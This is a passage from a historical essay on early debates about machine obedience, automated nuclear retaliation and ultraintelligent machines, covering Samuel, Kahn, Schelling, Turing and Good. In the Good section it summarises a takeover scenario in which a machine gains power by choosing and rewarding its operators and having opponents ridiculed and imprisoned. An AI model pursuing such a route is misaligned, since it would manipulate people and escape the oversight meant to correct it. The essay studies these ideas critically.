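Businessmen could read both sides in Fortune in October 1964. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) discussed the fears that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would surpass people, and that people would hand over important decisions to them because their answers look so neat. He thought the magazine had already refuted the first fear. He featured Samuel prominently in his discussion of the second, as someone close to the centre of a field whose members disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" even about what they had achieved.

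By then the checkers program consistently beat its author. Samuel told Burck that the program was still not his superior, because it won through memory, accuracy and speed, using a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. He also held that instructing a machine to be intelligent requires a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding, than the machine will display. He concluded that people, as the originators, would stay on top.

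Samuel's own checkers program is awkward evidence for this reply. Because he understood how it learned, he could produce a player better than himself without first understanding checkers at the level it reached. If a machine outplayed its owner in business or war, its lack of imagination would do little to reassure him.

Samuel acknowledged an "apparent exception", a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He thought building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck supported this by estimating that duplicating the brain's cells and connections, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, would cost more than $1 quintillion. His own figures give a far lower total. Ten billion cells with an average of 100 connections each would cost $500 million for the cells and $10 billion for the connections, less than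 half of what the United States spent on the Apollo programme. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the highest number he mentions, the total is only about $1 trillion.

Samuel's better reason was that nobody knew how the brain's cells were connected. He argued that people would get closer to copying the brain only as they came to understand thinking, and that their control would grow with their understanding. But in his article Burck also described the Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built to recognise letters and numbers. It strengthened its own connections after successful responses. Rosenblatt needed to understand the procedure for strengthening them, but not the pattern that resulted. So a machine could improve without its maker's understanding keeping pace, and Samuel gave no reason why this should stop at letters and numbers. In 1981 Samuel still dismissed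 Wiener's later worries as "an almost paranoid obsession", and in the same comments he criticised Wiener for having once mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones.

Burck presented the views of people who found obedience itself worrying. The psychologist Ulric Neisser pointed out that a human decision-maker is supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, whereas a computer can be relied on only in situations its programmer anticipated. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had warned in Science that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make any judgment. Burck called such warnings one-sided because they rested on supposition rather than experience, but he admitted that their point was valid.

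He answered that programming forces people to formulate their problems so thoroughly that they can hardly overlook a program's shortcomings, and that competitors would punish any company that surrendered its judgment to a machine. The first claim is too hopeful. Writing a problem down exposes the gaps a programmer can see, but he may still precisely specify the wrong problem. Competition is a better safeguard, at least against errors that show up in a company's accounts, but it takes time and works by letting some firms fail. A country that puts a computer in control of its missiles can't rely on either safeguard.

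### Having a maker and having foresight

The argument that machines do only what they are told is persuasive partly because "told" can mean two things. It can mean that what the machine does follows from its instructions, or that the person who gave the instructions also knew what would follow and wanted it. Samuel established that machines do what they are told in the first sense, but his readers were reassured because they understood the word in the second.

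A very short program can follow its instructions exactly and still surprise its programmer. One such program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, it finishes in 10 steps. Starting from 27, it needs 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The machine does only what the programmer told it to do, without learning, randomness or faults, but he would be very unlikely to guess how much the two runs differ without working through the steps.

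Turing wrote in 1950 that machines "take me by surprise with great frequency". He blamed the contrary view on the mistaken idea that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had also proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever print a given symbol. This means that people who write a program cannot know what it will do without examining it, though they can check many ordinary programs thoroughly.

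The phrase "the programmer" also suggests that one person wrote the program. In a passage that Burck quotes, Newell and Simon imagined a very large program that different people had written independently over a long period, and that could modify itself from experience. They were discussing whether a machine could be creative, but their example also raises the question of whose intentions the program carries out. Each author might know what his own part was for, but none would know how the parts would behave together, so nobody who wrote the instructions would have foreseen the result.

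The argument does dispose of one fear, that a computer of the kind Samuel knew might develop a grudge or a wish to rule. It is also useful when something goes wrong, because it directs attention to what people wrote and what they failed to consider. But it offers no protection against a bad instruction, which a computer will carry out as exactly as a good one.

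## Nuclear strategists and automatic retaliation

The military analysts who worried about a machine starting a war feared that a computer told to fire when its sensors reported an attack would also fire when the sensors were wrong. This did not contradict Hartree or Samuel, since the computer would be following its instructions. The analysts therefore treated automatic retaliation, a nuclear response that sensors and computers start with no human decision at the time, as a problem of command. They asked who should give the order, on what evidence, and how much time that person would have, and their answers did not depend on whether machines could think.

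### An earthquake in San Francisco

Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had helped to lead radar development at MIT during the war, wrote a play about the problem before anyone had built the equipment. Fortune printed *Pilot Lights of the Apocalypse* in January 1946, five months after Hiroshima. Brians summarises the plot in *Nuclear Holocausts*, a bibliography of atomic war in fiction. The president, touring an underground defence post in the western United States, learns that bombs are planted in major cities around the world and that more are circling the Earth in satellites, ready for someone to bring them down. Then an earthquake hits San Francisco and misleads the colonel in charge, who orders a strike on Denmark and sets off a world war. The post soon collapses too.

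A man gives the order in this play, however automatic the weapons are, so a rule requiring a human decision would not have saved anybody. The colonel has the authority to wait, but he can't tell an earthquake from a bomb, and he can't count on having any weapons left if he takes an hour to find out. The choice of Denmark is a joke, but nobody can in fact tell from an explosion alone who caused it. Radar had a similar limitation, because an echo shows only that something is there, and someone still has to work out what it is.

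Ridenour remained willing to work for the military after writing this. In 1950 he became the first Chief Scientist of the Air Force, which was about to automate much of its air defence.

### SAGE and the meaning of "semi-automatic"

In October 1953, two months after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb, the American government decided to build a new warning system that would rely on automation. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Defense Department, describes the system's central part, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which linked the country's warning and air-defence equipment through computers. Most of SAGE was in place by 1960.

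SAGE dealt with an approaching aircraft in four steps:

1. Radar stations swept the sky. Equipment at each station turned the echoes into digital messages and sent them over telephone lines to a direction centre.
2. The centre's computer put the reports from several radars on one map. It joined successive positions of the same object into a track with a speed and a heading.
3. Operators watched the tracks on screens and could select one by pointing a light-sensitive gun at it. They compared the tracks with the flight plans of known aircraft, and an officer decided whether to treat an unexplained one as hostile.
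4. If the officer sent up interceptors, the computer calculated where they could meet the target and transmitted steering instructions by radio. On some aircraft the instructions went directly to the autopilot. The pilot made the final attack with the help of his own radar.

The system was called semi-automatic because the computer did the calculating while an officer judged whether a track was an enemy, what to send against it, and whether to shoot. Engineers now call this arrangement a human in the loop. The officer had real power, but he had to base his decisions on a picture that the computer had put together. Although he could overrule a suspicious track by checking a flight plan, he could do nothing about an aircraft that the radars had missed.

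Two other things made SAGE fairly safe. A bomber needed hours to cross the Arctic and Canada, which left time for a telephone call or for a pilot to go and look. SAGE was also limited to defence. A mistake could still be terrible, because some interceptors carried nuclear rockets, but no part of SAGE could send American bombers to attack the Soviet Union.

Missiles removed the first of these advantages. Wainstein and colleagues report that the expectation of intercontinental missiles led to cutbacks in the warning systems against bombers just as they were being finished. The Air Force turned instead to radars and satellites that could detect missiles. These would give perhaps fifteen minutes' notice. There was no interceptor to send up for a closer look, and the only decision left in those minutes was whether to retaliate.

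### Bombers that turn back

The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, had to be able to get them off the ground before an attack destroyed them. In the later 1950s, as Wainstein and colleagues recount, it put a growing share of the force on 15-minute alert. Crews that take off that quickly will sometimes do so because of a false alarm, so the command also adopted a rule it called positive control.

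Under a rule that a news agency reported on 7 April 1958, bombers would fly to a holding point, known as the fail-safe point, and continue to their targets only if they received "additional, unequivocal orders" from the President. If they heard nothing, they would turn round and fly home. The strategist Herman Kahn discussed the report in a book two years later, and John Wohlstetter (2010) summarises the rule in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings on nuclear strategy.

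Under positive control, bombers turn back unless they receive an order to attack, whereas under the opposite rule they continue to their targets unless someone recalls them. The two rules give the same result as long as the radio works. If it fails after a false alarm, bombers that need an order go home, but bombers that need a recall start a war. If it fails after a real attack, bombers that need a recall retaliate, but bombers that need an order go home and the country has no retaliation. Positive control therefore protects against accidental war by accepting a risk that retaliation will fail, since an enemy could prevent it by destroying the President's communications and leaving the bombers intact.

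The RAND analysts Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, called positive signals "essential to avoid war by accident or miscalculation". They added that the control system had to survive the attack it was meant to deter. They wanted the Air Force to spend much more on protected command centres and on communications that an enemy could not black out. They also suggested locks on the weapons that would open only with a coded combination from a responsible command.

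The locks addressed a human weakness, which is that a bomber crew obeys any order that looks genuine, including one from a madman. In Peter George's 1958 novel *Red Alert*, an American general uses his position to send bombers against Russia because he believes that war is inevitable and that his country must strike first. In the better-known *Fail-Safe* (1962), the system itself breaks down after Russian jamming. Brians notes in *The Causes of Nuclear War* that defenders of the real procedures had answers to the novel's detailed criticisms. *The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr, 2010) presents *SAC Command Post*, a documentary that the Air Force produced to rebut this kind of story.

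Positive control also had a limit, because ballistic missiles of the period could not turn back after launch. A bomber took hours to reach its target and could circle while someone checked, but a person had to be sure before launching a missile.

### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn worked at RAND and enjoyed shocking his audiences. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), based on his lectures at Princeton, he imagined a weapon that would go off without a human decision. He supposed that, for about $10 billion, a country builds a device able to destroy all human life and buries it thousands of feet underground. A computer connects the device to hundreds of sensors across the United States and sets it off if five nuclear bombs explode over the country. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

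The sensors, at least, were realistic. By 1960 newspapers had reported on a "bomb alarm" system to detect nuclear explosions on American soil as they happened, and the military later leased such a system from Western Union.

Kahn judged a deterrent by six properties, listed by John Wohlstetter. It should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. Kahn's account of the machine suggests roughly these scores.

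| Property | How the Doomsday Machine does |
|---|---|
| Frightening | As well as anything could. An enemy who attacks dies along with everyone else. |
| Inexorable | Very well. An attacker can't reach it, and no leader can lose his nerve at the last moment. |
| Persuasive | Very well, provided the enemy knows about it, since he has no bluff to call. |
| Cheap | Well. The price is about a sixth of the yearly American defence budget at its Korean War height. |
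| Not prone to accidents | Doubtful. One stray bomb would not set it off, but a programming error could. |
| Controllable | It fails completely. |

Kahn wrote that the machine seemed "ideal" for deterring a direct attack, apart from problems such as coding errors, which he considered important. He made this remark in brackets and did not discuss it further, but in 1969 experts would argue at length over whether anyone could write reliable software for missile defence. Even a tiny error rate matters when the machine has to run for decades and a single false trigger, unlike an accident with an ordinary weapon, would kill everyone. If the chance of a false trigger were one in a thousand each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance over fifty years would be about 5 percent.

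He objected mainly to what happens if deterrence fails. A failure, he wrote, "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. Deterrence might fail because of an error or a reckless enemy. A sensible government would want to limit the damage in either case, but the machine makes that impossible, which is also why it is such a good threat.

Kahn then considered a version without the computer, which decision-makers could reliably control and only they could set off. He still thought it "not controllable enough", because no government would want to spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. His objection was therefore only partly to the computer. Requiring a person to press the button makes an accidental explosion less likely, but that person can still only do nothing or kill everyone.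 This part of his argument counts against the view that a human decision makes a weapon safe.

Kahn also imagined a more ambitious version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its computer would follow world affairs, and the United States would publish a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union. If the computer detected a violation, it would blow up the world. Kahn expected the Soviets to hurry to build their own machine and publish their code first. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine, so the two codes could not both be obeyed. Kahn's joke raises a practical problem, because a machine that recognises forbidden acts needs rules for every case that might arise, whereas one that counts explosions needs only sensors. Wiener had already used his war-game machine to show how badly a rule can match what the people who wrote it want.

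Kahn thought many officials already talked as if any nuclear war would be total and automatic, and he invented the machine to show them what that meant, not to advocate building one. He had once been wary of discussing it, in case "some colonel" drew up a formal requirement for one, and was surprised to find that everybody rejected it. He attributed this partly to the United States and the Soviet Union both having too much to lose, but he worried about later powers that might be rich enough to build advanced weapons and desperate enough to gamble everything.

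He worried more about a milder device, the Homicide Pact Machine, with which the two sides would automatically destroy each other if deterrence failed. He observed that policy-makers would rather be killed by the other side than by their own equipment. He considered the arrangement dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

### Schelling and the value of being able to wait

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had been at RAND, asked why anyone would need to respond so fast, whereas Kahn had asked what an automatic response would do. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in September 1960, and Air Force Magazine reprinted it that December. It began with novels, because Schelling thought novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how a war might start. He particularly admired *Red Alert*. He found in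 such stories the "widespread sensation that the machines are taking over", which he thought left out a step.

"Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen does no harm until someone decides to launch an attack because of it. The remedy was therefore to prevent accidents and also to change the circumstances in which frightened people make decisions.

Schelling argued that the advantage of striking first leads leaders to act on poor evidence. If a surprise attack could destroy most of a leader's weapons on the ground, he may have almost none left by the time he is certain that an attack is under way. His opponent has the same fear, and each knows that the other has it, so each has a reason to strike before the other does. Without the advantage of striking first, a leader could wait an hour for better evidence at little risk.

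Schelling gave no formula, but simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much the vulnerability of weapons matters. Suppose a leader counts a war started by mistake as a loss of 100. If the warning is real and he waits, he loses his vulnerable weapons, which he counts as a further loss of 300. Launching then seems the lesser evil once he thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that the warning is real, because 0.25 × 300 equals 0.75 × 100. If most of the weapons are in submarines and he counts the loss from waiting as only 10, he should hold back unless he is about 91 percent sure. No leader would calculate like this, but whatever the numbers, the less he stands to lose by waiting, the surer he should be before launching. Protecting the weapons therefore makes a false alarm much less dangerous, even if the radar is no more reliable.

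A second gain was that if Soviet leaders knew the Americans could safely wait, they had less reason to fear a panicky American attack, and so less reason to panic themselves.

Schelling used this to distinguish weapons that are prone to accidents from weapons that are prone to accidental war. Critics said that keeping bombers constantly in the air would cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground, and he accepted this for the sake of argument. But with part of the force safely airborne, commanders would feel less pressure to act on an ambiguous warning, so the country might have more crashes but a lower risk of war. For a similar reason, he doubted that fewer weapons would always be safer, since a small, exposed force could make both sides more nervous.

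He also saw that spending on faster warning competed with spending on protection. Better warning would help a country launch within fifteen minutes, but the country would then face an awful choice at every alarm. He added that the equipment would be useless if the person in charge proved "too indecisive, or too wise" to act as fast as a computer. He wanted weapons that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

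Schelling's claim that decisions rather than accidents cause war holds only while people are still making the decisions, a limit he did not discuss. Switching on Kahn's machine is the last decision anyone makes. After that, an accident can cause a war without involving the frightened leader whom Schelling wanted to calm. His argument therefore offers no help once such a machine is running, though it is a good reason never to build one.

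It also depends on whether the people who command the weapons would survive. Wohlstetter and Rowen had pointed out the year before that a submarine that survives an attack is of little use if everyone who could give it an order is dead. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes still has a reason to hurry, even if his missiles are well protected.

### The case for an automatic answer

Kahn's reasoning supplies one argument for automating retaliation. Retaliating after a nuclear attack would not bring back the dead. In a passage that John Wohlstetter reproduces, Kahn wrote that if the President's anger cooled long enough for him to think, he would see that revenge might make less sense than trying to make the best of a bad situation. An enemy who foresees this may not believe the threat of retaliation. A machine cannot reconsider, so its owner's threat remains believable even when carrying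 it out would be senseless.

Schelling favoured careful, limited retaliation that would leave room to end a war. He admitted that an enemy might then expect war to be less destructive and be less afraid to start one, which he called "a genuine dilemma". But he argued that the dangerous enemy is often a frightened one, who is more likely to hold off if he believes that the Americans will look carefully before they shoot.

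Kahn answered that a small risk of utter destruction might deter a nation better than the certainty of a lesser loss. An enemy could never be sure that the Americans would not retaliate in anger or by mistake, and this doubt would probably be enough to deter it. If he was right, automation adds only a little credibility and has enormous drawbacks. Neither man could prove his case, because there is no record of what prevented a war that didn't happen.

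The argument that leaders might not survive to order retaliation is harder to dismiss. According to Wainstein and colleagues, by the end of 1953 it was increasingly doubtful that the national command would survive a surprise attack. At the end of the decade the Strategic Air Command still considered its communications highly vulnerable, and it began planning airborne command posts. If these failed too, positive control would bring the bombers home even though war had begun.

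A defender of automation could borrow Schelling's reasoning. If retaliation will happen whether or not the leaders survive, they can wait to see whether the missiles are real instead of launching at the first warning. The machine would have to react to nuclear explosions rather than radar, because seagulls and meteors can look like missiles on a radar screen. A machine triggered by five nuclear explosions would be far harder to fool than a general with fifteen minutes to decide. But it still couldn't distinguish an attack ordered in Moscow from one arranged by a third country, or accept a surrender.

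### Perimeter

The Soviet Union later built something close to this. Blair (2014), a former American missile-launch officer who became a leading researcher on nuclear command, attributes the choice to the two countries' politics. The Americans had authorised some generals and admirals in advance to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with their leaders. Soviet leaders refused to delegate such authority, which was unacceptable in a system they ran from the top. Instead, they dug deep bunkers and built Perimeter, a "dead hand" that automated retaliation and entered service in the mid-1980s.

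The system may have been less automatic than its nickname suggests. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later said that it left the last step to a small crew in a bunker. By his account, the high command first had to activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the leadership failed, the crew could launch command rockets, which would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. This would have kept humans in the loop, but they would have had nobody to consult and very little information beyond what their equipment showed.

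Perimeter resembles Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine much more closely than his Doomsday Machine, because its target was the enemy and not the human race. It is therefore not a counterexample to his prediction that neither superpower would build a Doomsday Machine. Kahn had also warned that people were getting used to the idea of a Homicide Pact Machine.

The Soviet system supports one argument for automation and weakens the other. The government thought the loss of its leaders so serious a danger that it mechanised most of its reply. But it kept the system secret, and a threat can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. The Western public learned of the system only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. George had built the ending of *Red Alert* around the same mistake. In the novel, the Russians have a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks them, but they have not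 yet announced it when the general sends his bombers.

The hope that an assured reply would let leaders wait was also largely disappointed. Blair notes that the Soviets followed the Americans in adopting launch on warning, which allowed them to fire their missiles when satellites and radars reported an incoming attack, before anything had exploded. He calls the policy accident-prone, and several false warnings between 1960 and 1983 support his view. Perimeter reduced Soviet leaders' need to act on such a report, but they kept the option.

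## The expectation that machines would surpass people

The machines that worried the nuclear strategists, including Perimeter's sensors, did not have to be clever, but Turing, Good and several American AI researchers expected a machine that would think better than any person. Most of the people who expected such a machine also hoped to help build it, even though some of them said openly that it might take control or wipe out the human race.

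### Turing on the radio

On 15 May 1951 Turing gave the third of five talks about computers on the Third Programme, the BBC's most intellectual radio service. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, finds that speakers in the series repeatedly assured listeners that the work was unlikely to lead to electronic brains, with Turing as the exception. Turing thought it "not altogether unreasonable" to call computers brains. He reasoned that a computer with the right program can replace any other calculating machine. If a brain is a kind of machine, he concluded, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

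He did not think this would be easy. In a letter of about June 1951, which Gonçalves reproduces, he told the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley that any attempt to draw a sharp line between the abilities of machines and brains would fail. He considered the difference largely one of quantity. But he also thought that a machine might need more storage than people would ever have, or that people might have enough storage but never find the program.

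Turing then asked his listeners where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. Even if people could keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility of being superseded by the pig or the rat, which nobody worries about because people have lived with both for a very long time without seeing them become much cleverer. He considered the danger from machines much closer.

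Turing went further in his other talk that year, in which he expected machines to take control. He said they would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could learn by talking to one another. These are reasons to expect machines to learn more than people, but they do not explain how machines would gain power over people. A brilliant machine without money or weapons would still be under the control of its owner, who could unplug it. Turing mentioned switching machines off only in passing and did not ask whether it would work.

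Readers still disagree about how worried Turing was. Oxford University Press's blog (2018) called him "a voice of sanity" amid the hysteria of the 1940s because he described the prospect of machines superseding humans as remote. His full phrase, however, was "remote but not astronomically remote", and he added that the prospect was certainly something that could cause anxiety. He seems to have believed that thinking machines were a long way off but would overtake people quickly once they arrived, so quoting only one of these beliefs can make him sound either complacent or alarmed.

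Turing was also partly joking. He predicted that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, and he plainly enjoyed the thought. But he had made the same point more seriously in 1948 and 1950, when he listed people's unwillingness to admit a possible rival among the objections to machine intelligence and dismissed it as emotional.

The broadcast caused little alarm. A typical Third Programme talk had about 90,000 listeners. Jones found only one review of any of the five talks, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's magazine The Listener. Armstrong disliked the idea of thinking machines, but he said that it did not frighten him and that he considered it a misuse of words.

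### Good's machine that designs machines

Good described a different way for machines to surpass people. On 17 December 1958, while working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service, he lectured at IBM's research laboratory in New York State, mostly about the brain and Rosenblatt's Perceptron. He said he was "rather shaken" by the idea of a large steel lobster wandering about Westchester County. On the last page of the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote much more calmly about a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that would be able to design a better one. At that point, he thought, an "explosion" would clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work.

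He returned to the subject in an essay of 1962 and gave the argument its best-known form in 1965. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers too, so the improvement would repeat itself in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
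5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile.

Turing expected machines to surpass people through learning and conversation, while Good expected them to do it by building their successors. Good's version is more precise, but whether it holds depends on how people make the first machine. If they design it from an understanding of intelligence, a better designer should be able to improve on their work. But Good pointed out in 1959 that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, and he favoured machines built partly from random networks that would learn. An ultraintelligent machine made this way might understand its own workings no better than its makers did. It could still ask for a larger copy of itself, which would require factories but no new understanding of intelligence.

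The idea of an explosion also had a predecessor in von Neumann's December 1949 lectures on machines that build other machines, which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. Von Neumann held that a machine below a critical size can produce only simpler ones, but that a machine above it can produce machines "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". He was discussing complexity in general, not intelligence, but Good also wrote of a "critical size". Good thought that no artificial brain would be really useful until it came close to that size, so people would pass very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many.

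### When improvement speeds up and when it stalls

Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he left out how much harder each new design might be than the last. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows the effect. Suppose that each machine does twice as much design work in a year as the machine that designed it, and that the first machine takes 10 years to design the second. Suppose also that each design takes *h* times as much work as the one before, with *h* greater than 1 because designers find the easy improvements first. The *n*th machine then takes 10 × (*h* ÷ 2)^(*n* − 1) years to design the next.

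| Growth in work per design (*h*) | Years for each of the first five designs | Total years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10, 7.5, 5.6, 4.2, 3.2 | about 31 |
| 2 times | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 |
| 4 times | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | 310 |

If the work grows by half with each design, the process still speeds up because ability grows faster than difficulty. The design times shrink so fast that any number of designs would fit into the first 40 years. No real process could do that, since someone has to build and test the machines, but Good described the same tendency to speed up. If the work doubles each time, progress is steady. If it quadruples, the sixth design would take 320 years, and the process has effectively stalled.

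Good's argument shows that a better designer gets more done, but not that the work required grows more slowly than the ability to do it, and logic alone can't settle that. He had some grounds for optimism. He expected that within ten years electronic parts would work perhaps a million times as fast as nerve cells, and he noted that people can direct artificial selection intelligently, whereas natural evolution is blind and wasteful.

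Samuel's checkers program, which improved rapidly and then stuck below master level, was evidence against the expectation that machines would surpass people. Good's lecture defines a machine as learning if it improves its procedure through experience, and as having "learning of type II" if it also improves its method of changing that procedure. An intelligence explosion requires type II learning, but Samuel's program had only the simpler kind, because Samuel himself fixed the rules for changing its weights.

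In September 1966, Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. He saw no reason why a machine could not have both, but said that existing programs could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage. Good had also asked how a machine could tell that it had improved. He suggested that it should favour simple hypotheses, but admitted that nobody had an adequate measure of simplicity.

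The model also shows that a stall would not keep people ahead. All three rows end with a machine 32 times as able as the first. If the first already surpasses its makers, slow progress gives them more time to prepare, but they remain less able than the machines.

### "Docile enough"

In 1959 Good wrote that the machines might bring about a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings, but he did not explain how to do this. A year later Wiener published his article on how easily people misstate what they want from a machine.

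By 1965 Good had changed the requirement. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes him as finding it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

Good's condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, is close to circular. Its makers could trust that advice only if the machine were already docile, and by then they would have solved most of the problem. On a more generous reading, people could ask an early machine that was only slightly cleverer than they were, while they could still check its answers, and use what they learned to control its successors. That might work if progress were slow, but Good expected the transition to be very short. He also expected machines to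 design all the later machines, and in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he asked, "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If he couldn't guess those principles, he had little reason to assume that the later machines would inherit the first one's docility.

Good left out the condition when he restated his conclusion, in a passage that appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. The same collection cuts off his more famous sentence just before the condition.

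In 1970 Good explained how a clever machine could gain power, a step that Turing had skipped. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch, and Good replied that it was "not as simple as that". As Muehlhauser quotes him, the machine could recommend its own operators and recommend that they be paid well. It could choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned. All but the last few steps look like ordinary good advice, and the machine needs only an owner who has found its advice worth taking. Good concluded that people should watch the motivation of machines as they watch that of politicians, although people can usually vote politicians out.

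### Why they wanted to build it anyway

I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might exterminate everyone, but he began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early. Others who took superior machines seriously also continued their work, and they gave various reasons.

Some simply wanted to see whether a thinking machine was possible. Howard Campaigne, in *Time Is*, told a military electronics conference on 16 September 1964 that if people could build one, they had to, as "a matter of self-respect". Campaigne, who worked at the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, compared the project to climbing Everest, reaching the poles, putting a man on the Moon and building a flying machine, which people had to do "no matter what the arguments against it". He agreed with a critic that machines ought to complement people rather than imitate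 them, but thought someone still had to show that a thinking machine could be built. His argument from self-respect takes no account of consequences, so objections about consequences cannot refute it. His comparisons are also badly chosen, since a thinking machine, unlike a climbed mountain, could go on to affect people after the feat was done.

Campaigne cited Good's remark about the last invention but left out Good's condition that the machine be docile. He also retold the legend of a talking head that the medieval friar Roger Bacon made to help defend England. The head spoke three times to a foolish assistant, got no sensible answer and smashed itself on the floor. Campaigne took this as a lesson about communication, and the failure that worried him was a machine that could not make its users understand it.

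Others pointed to foreign competition. In the same 1960 paper in which he listed the usual dismissals of intelligent machines, Paul Armer of RAND argued that Soviet effort in the field made American research urgent. Campaigne put Armer's paper in his bibliography. The argument was a reasonable answer to people who thought the work silly, but it didn't answer those who thought it dangerous. Having machines of one's own helps against a Soviet government with better ones, but if nobody can control the machines, a race brings the danger closer, whoever wins. The science writer C. Maxwell Cade recognized this problem in 1966. According to the passage in Muehlhauser's timeline, he expected that a nation led by a superior machine would dominate the rest, so each would feel driven to build one. A nation that limited what its machine knew would make the machine's decisions worse, while a nation that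 did not would surrender itself to the machine's judgment. Cade thought this would end in a dictatorship over the whole Earth, but he regarded the effort to build such machines as certain.

Minsky's remarks suggest that machines were not certain to surpass people. He told Burck in 1964 that a machine capable of reasonable conversation would come soon if researchers worked hard, but "if we loaf, we may never have it". Researchers who believed this could choose whether to continue, and Minsky chose to work hard.

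Good expected enormous benefits from the same event that created the danger. He imagined people handing every problem in science and technology over to machines, which would solve them. Herbert Simon looked forward to computers that would handle countless problems too poorly defined for people to solve. Anyone who thought war or disease might otherwise destroy civilisation could accept considerable risk for that help. A large benefit is a reason to build the machine eventually, but it justifies hurrying only if waiting is more dangerous. Good asserted in 1965 that survival depended on building it early, but in that opening statement he did not estimate the risk of hurrying or of waiting.

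Good also trusted that research would make the machines safer. In 1959 he argued that programs imitating intelligence on ordinary computers were especially important because they would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. This is a sensible argument for building weak machines before strong ones, though the same research could bring the strong ones sooner. His trust was greatest in 1982, when he suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine before they knew how to make it ethical, and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems for them. People would then find out whether the machine would help only after it was running.

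Some of them also doubted that losing control would be so bad. Minsky wrote in 1966 that the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change human aspirations, whether or not people could keep some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". That last phrase leaves open whether control was worth having, so it fits poorly with Scientific American's later description of the passage as a veiled warning. In 1970 Good considered a "zombie world", in which people had died out and left machines that were not conscious. He gave it a value of zero, and preferred it to societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. Those societies are a low standard, and he did not compare the zombie world with a society in which people were reasonably happy.

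Good did more than most to encourage discussion of the danger. In the 1970 paper he argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon justified discussing it, because the consequences would be so large. He called for an association to study it and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. But thinking about such machines remained mostly "extremely speculative" until about 2000, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on the danger. An association in 1970 would have had no ultraintelligent machine to examine and no agreed way to test a proposed safeguard. Some of Good's colleagues, including John McCarthy, thought this was a good reason to leave the subject alone for the time being.

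## The case for waiting

People who thought it too early to plan for a takeover disagreed about what machines would become. Mortimer Taube, a specialist in information retrieval, and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, expected digital computers to stay well short of human intelligence, so there would be no superior machine to prepare for. McCarthy thought that computers would probably surpass people in every way but still advised waiting.

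### Taube and Dreyfus on the limits of computers

Taube had a doctorate in philosophy, but he became known for a method of indexing documents that anticipated modern search systems. Garvey's *New Article on History of AI Criticism* (2021) describes him as an insider who criticised AI for the public good. In *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), Taube examined the evidence for machines that could translate, learn and make decisions as people do, and called thinking machines a myth.

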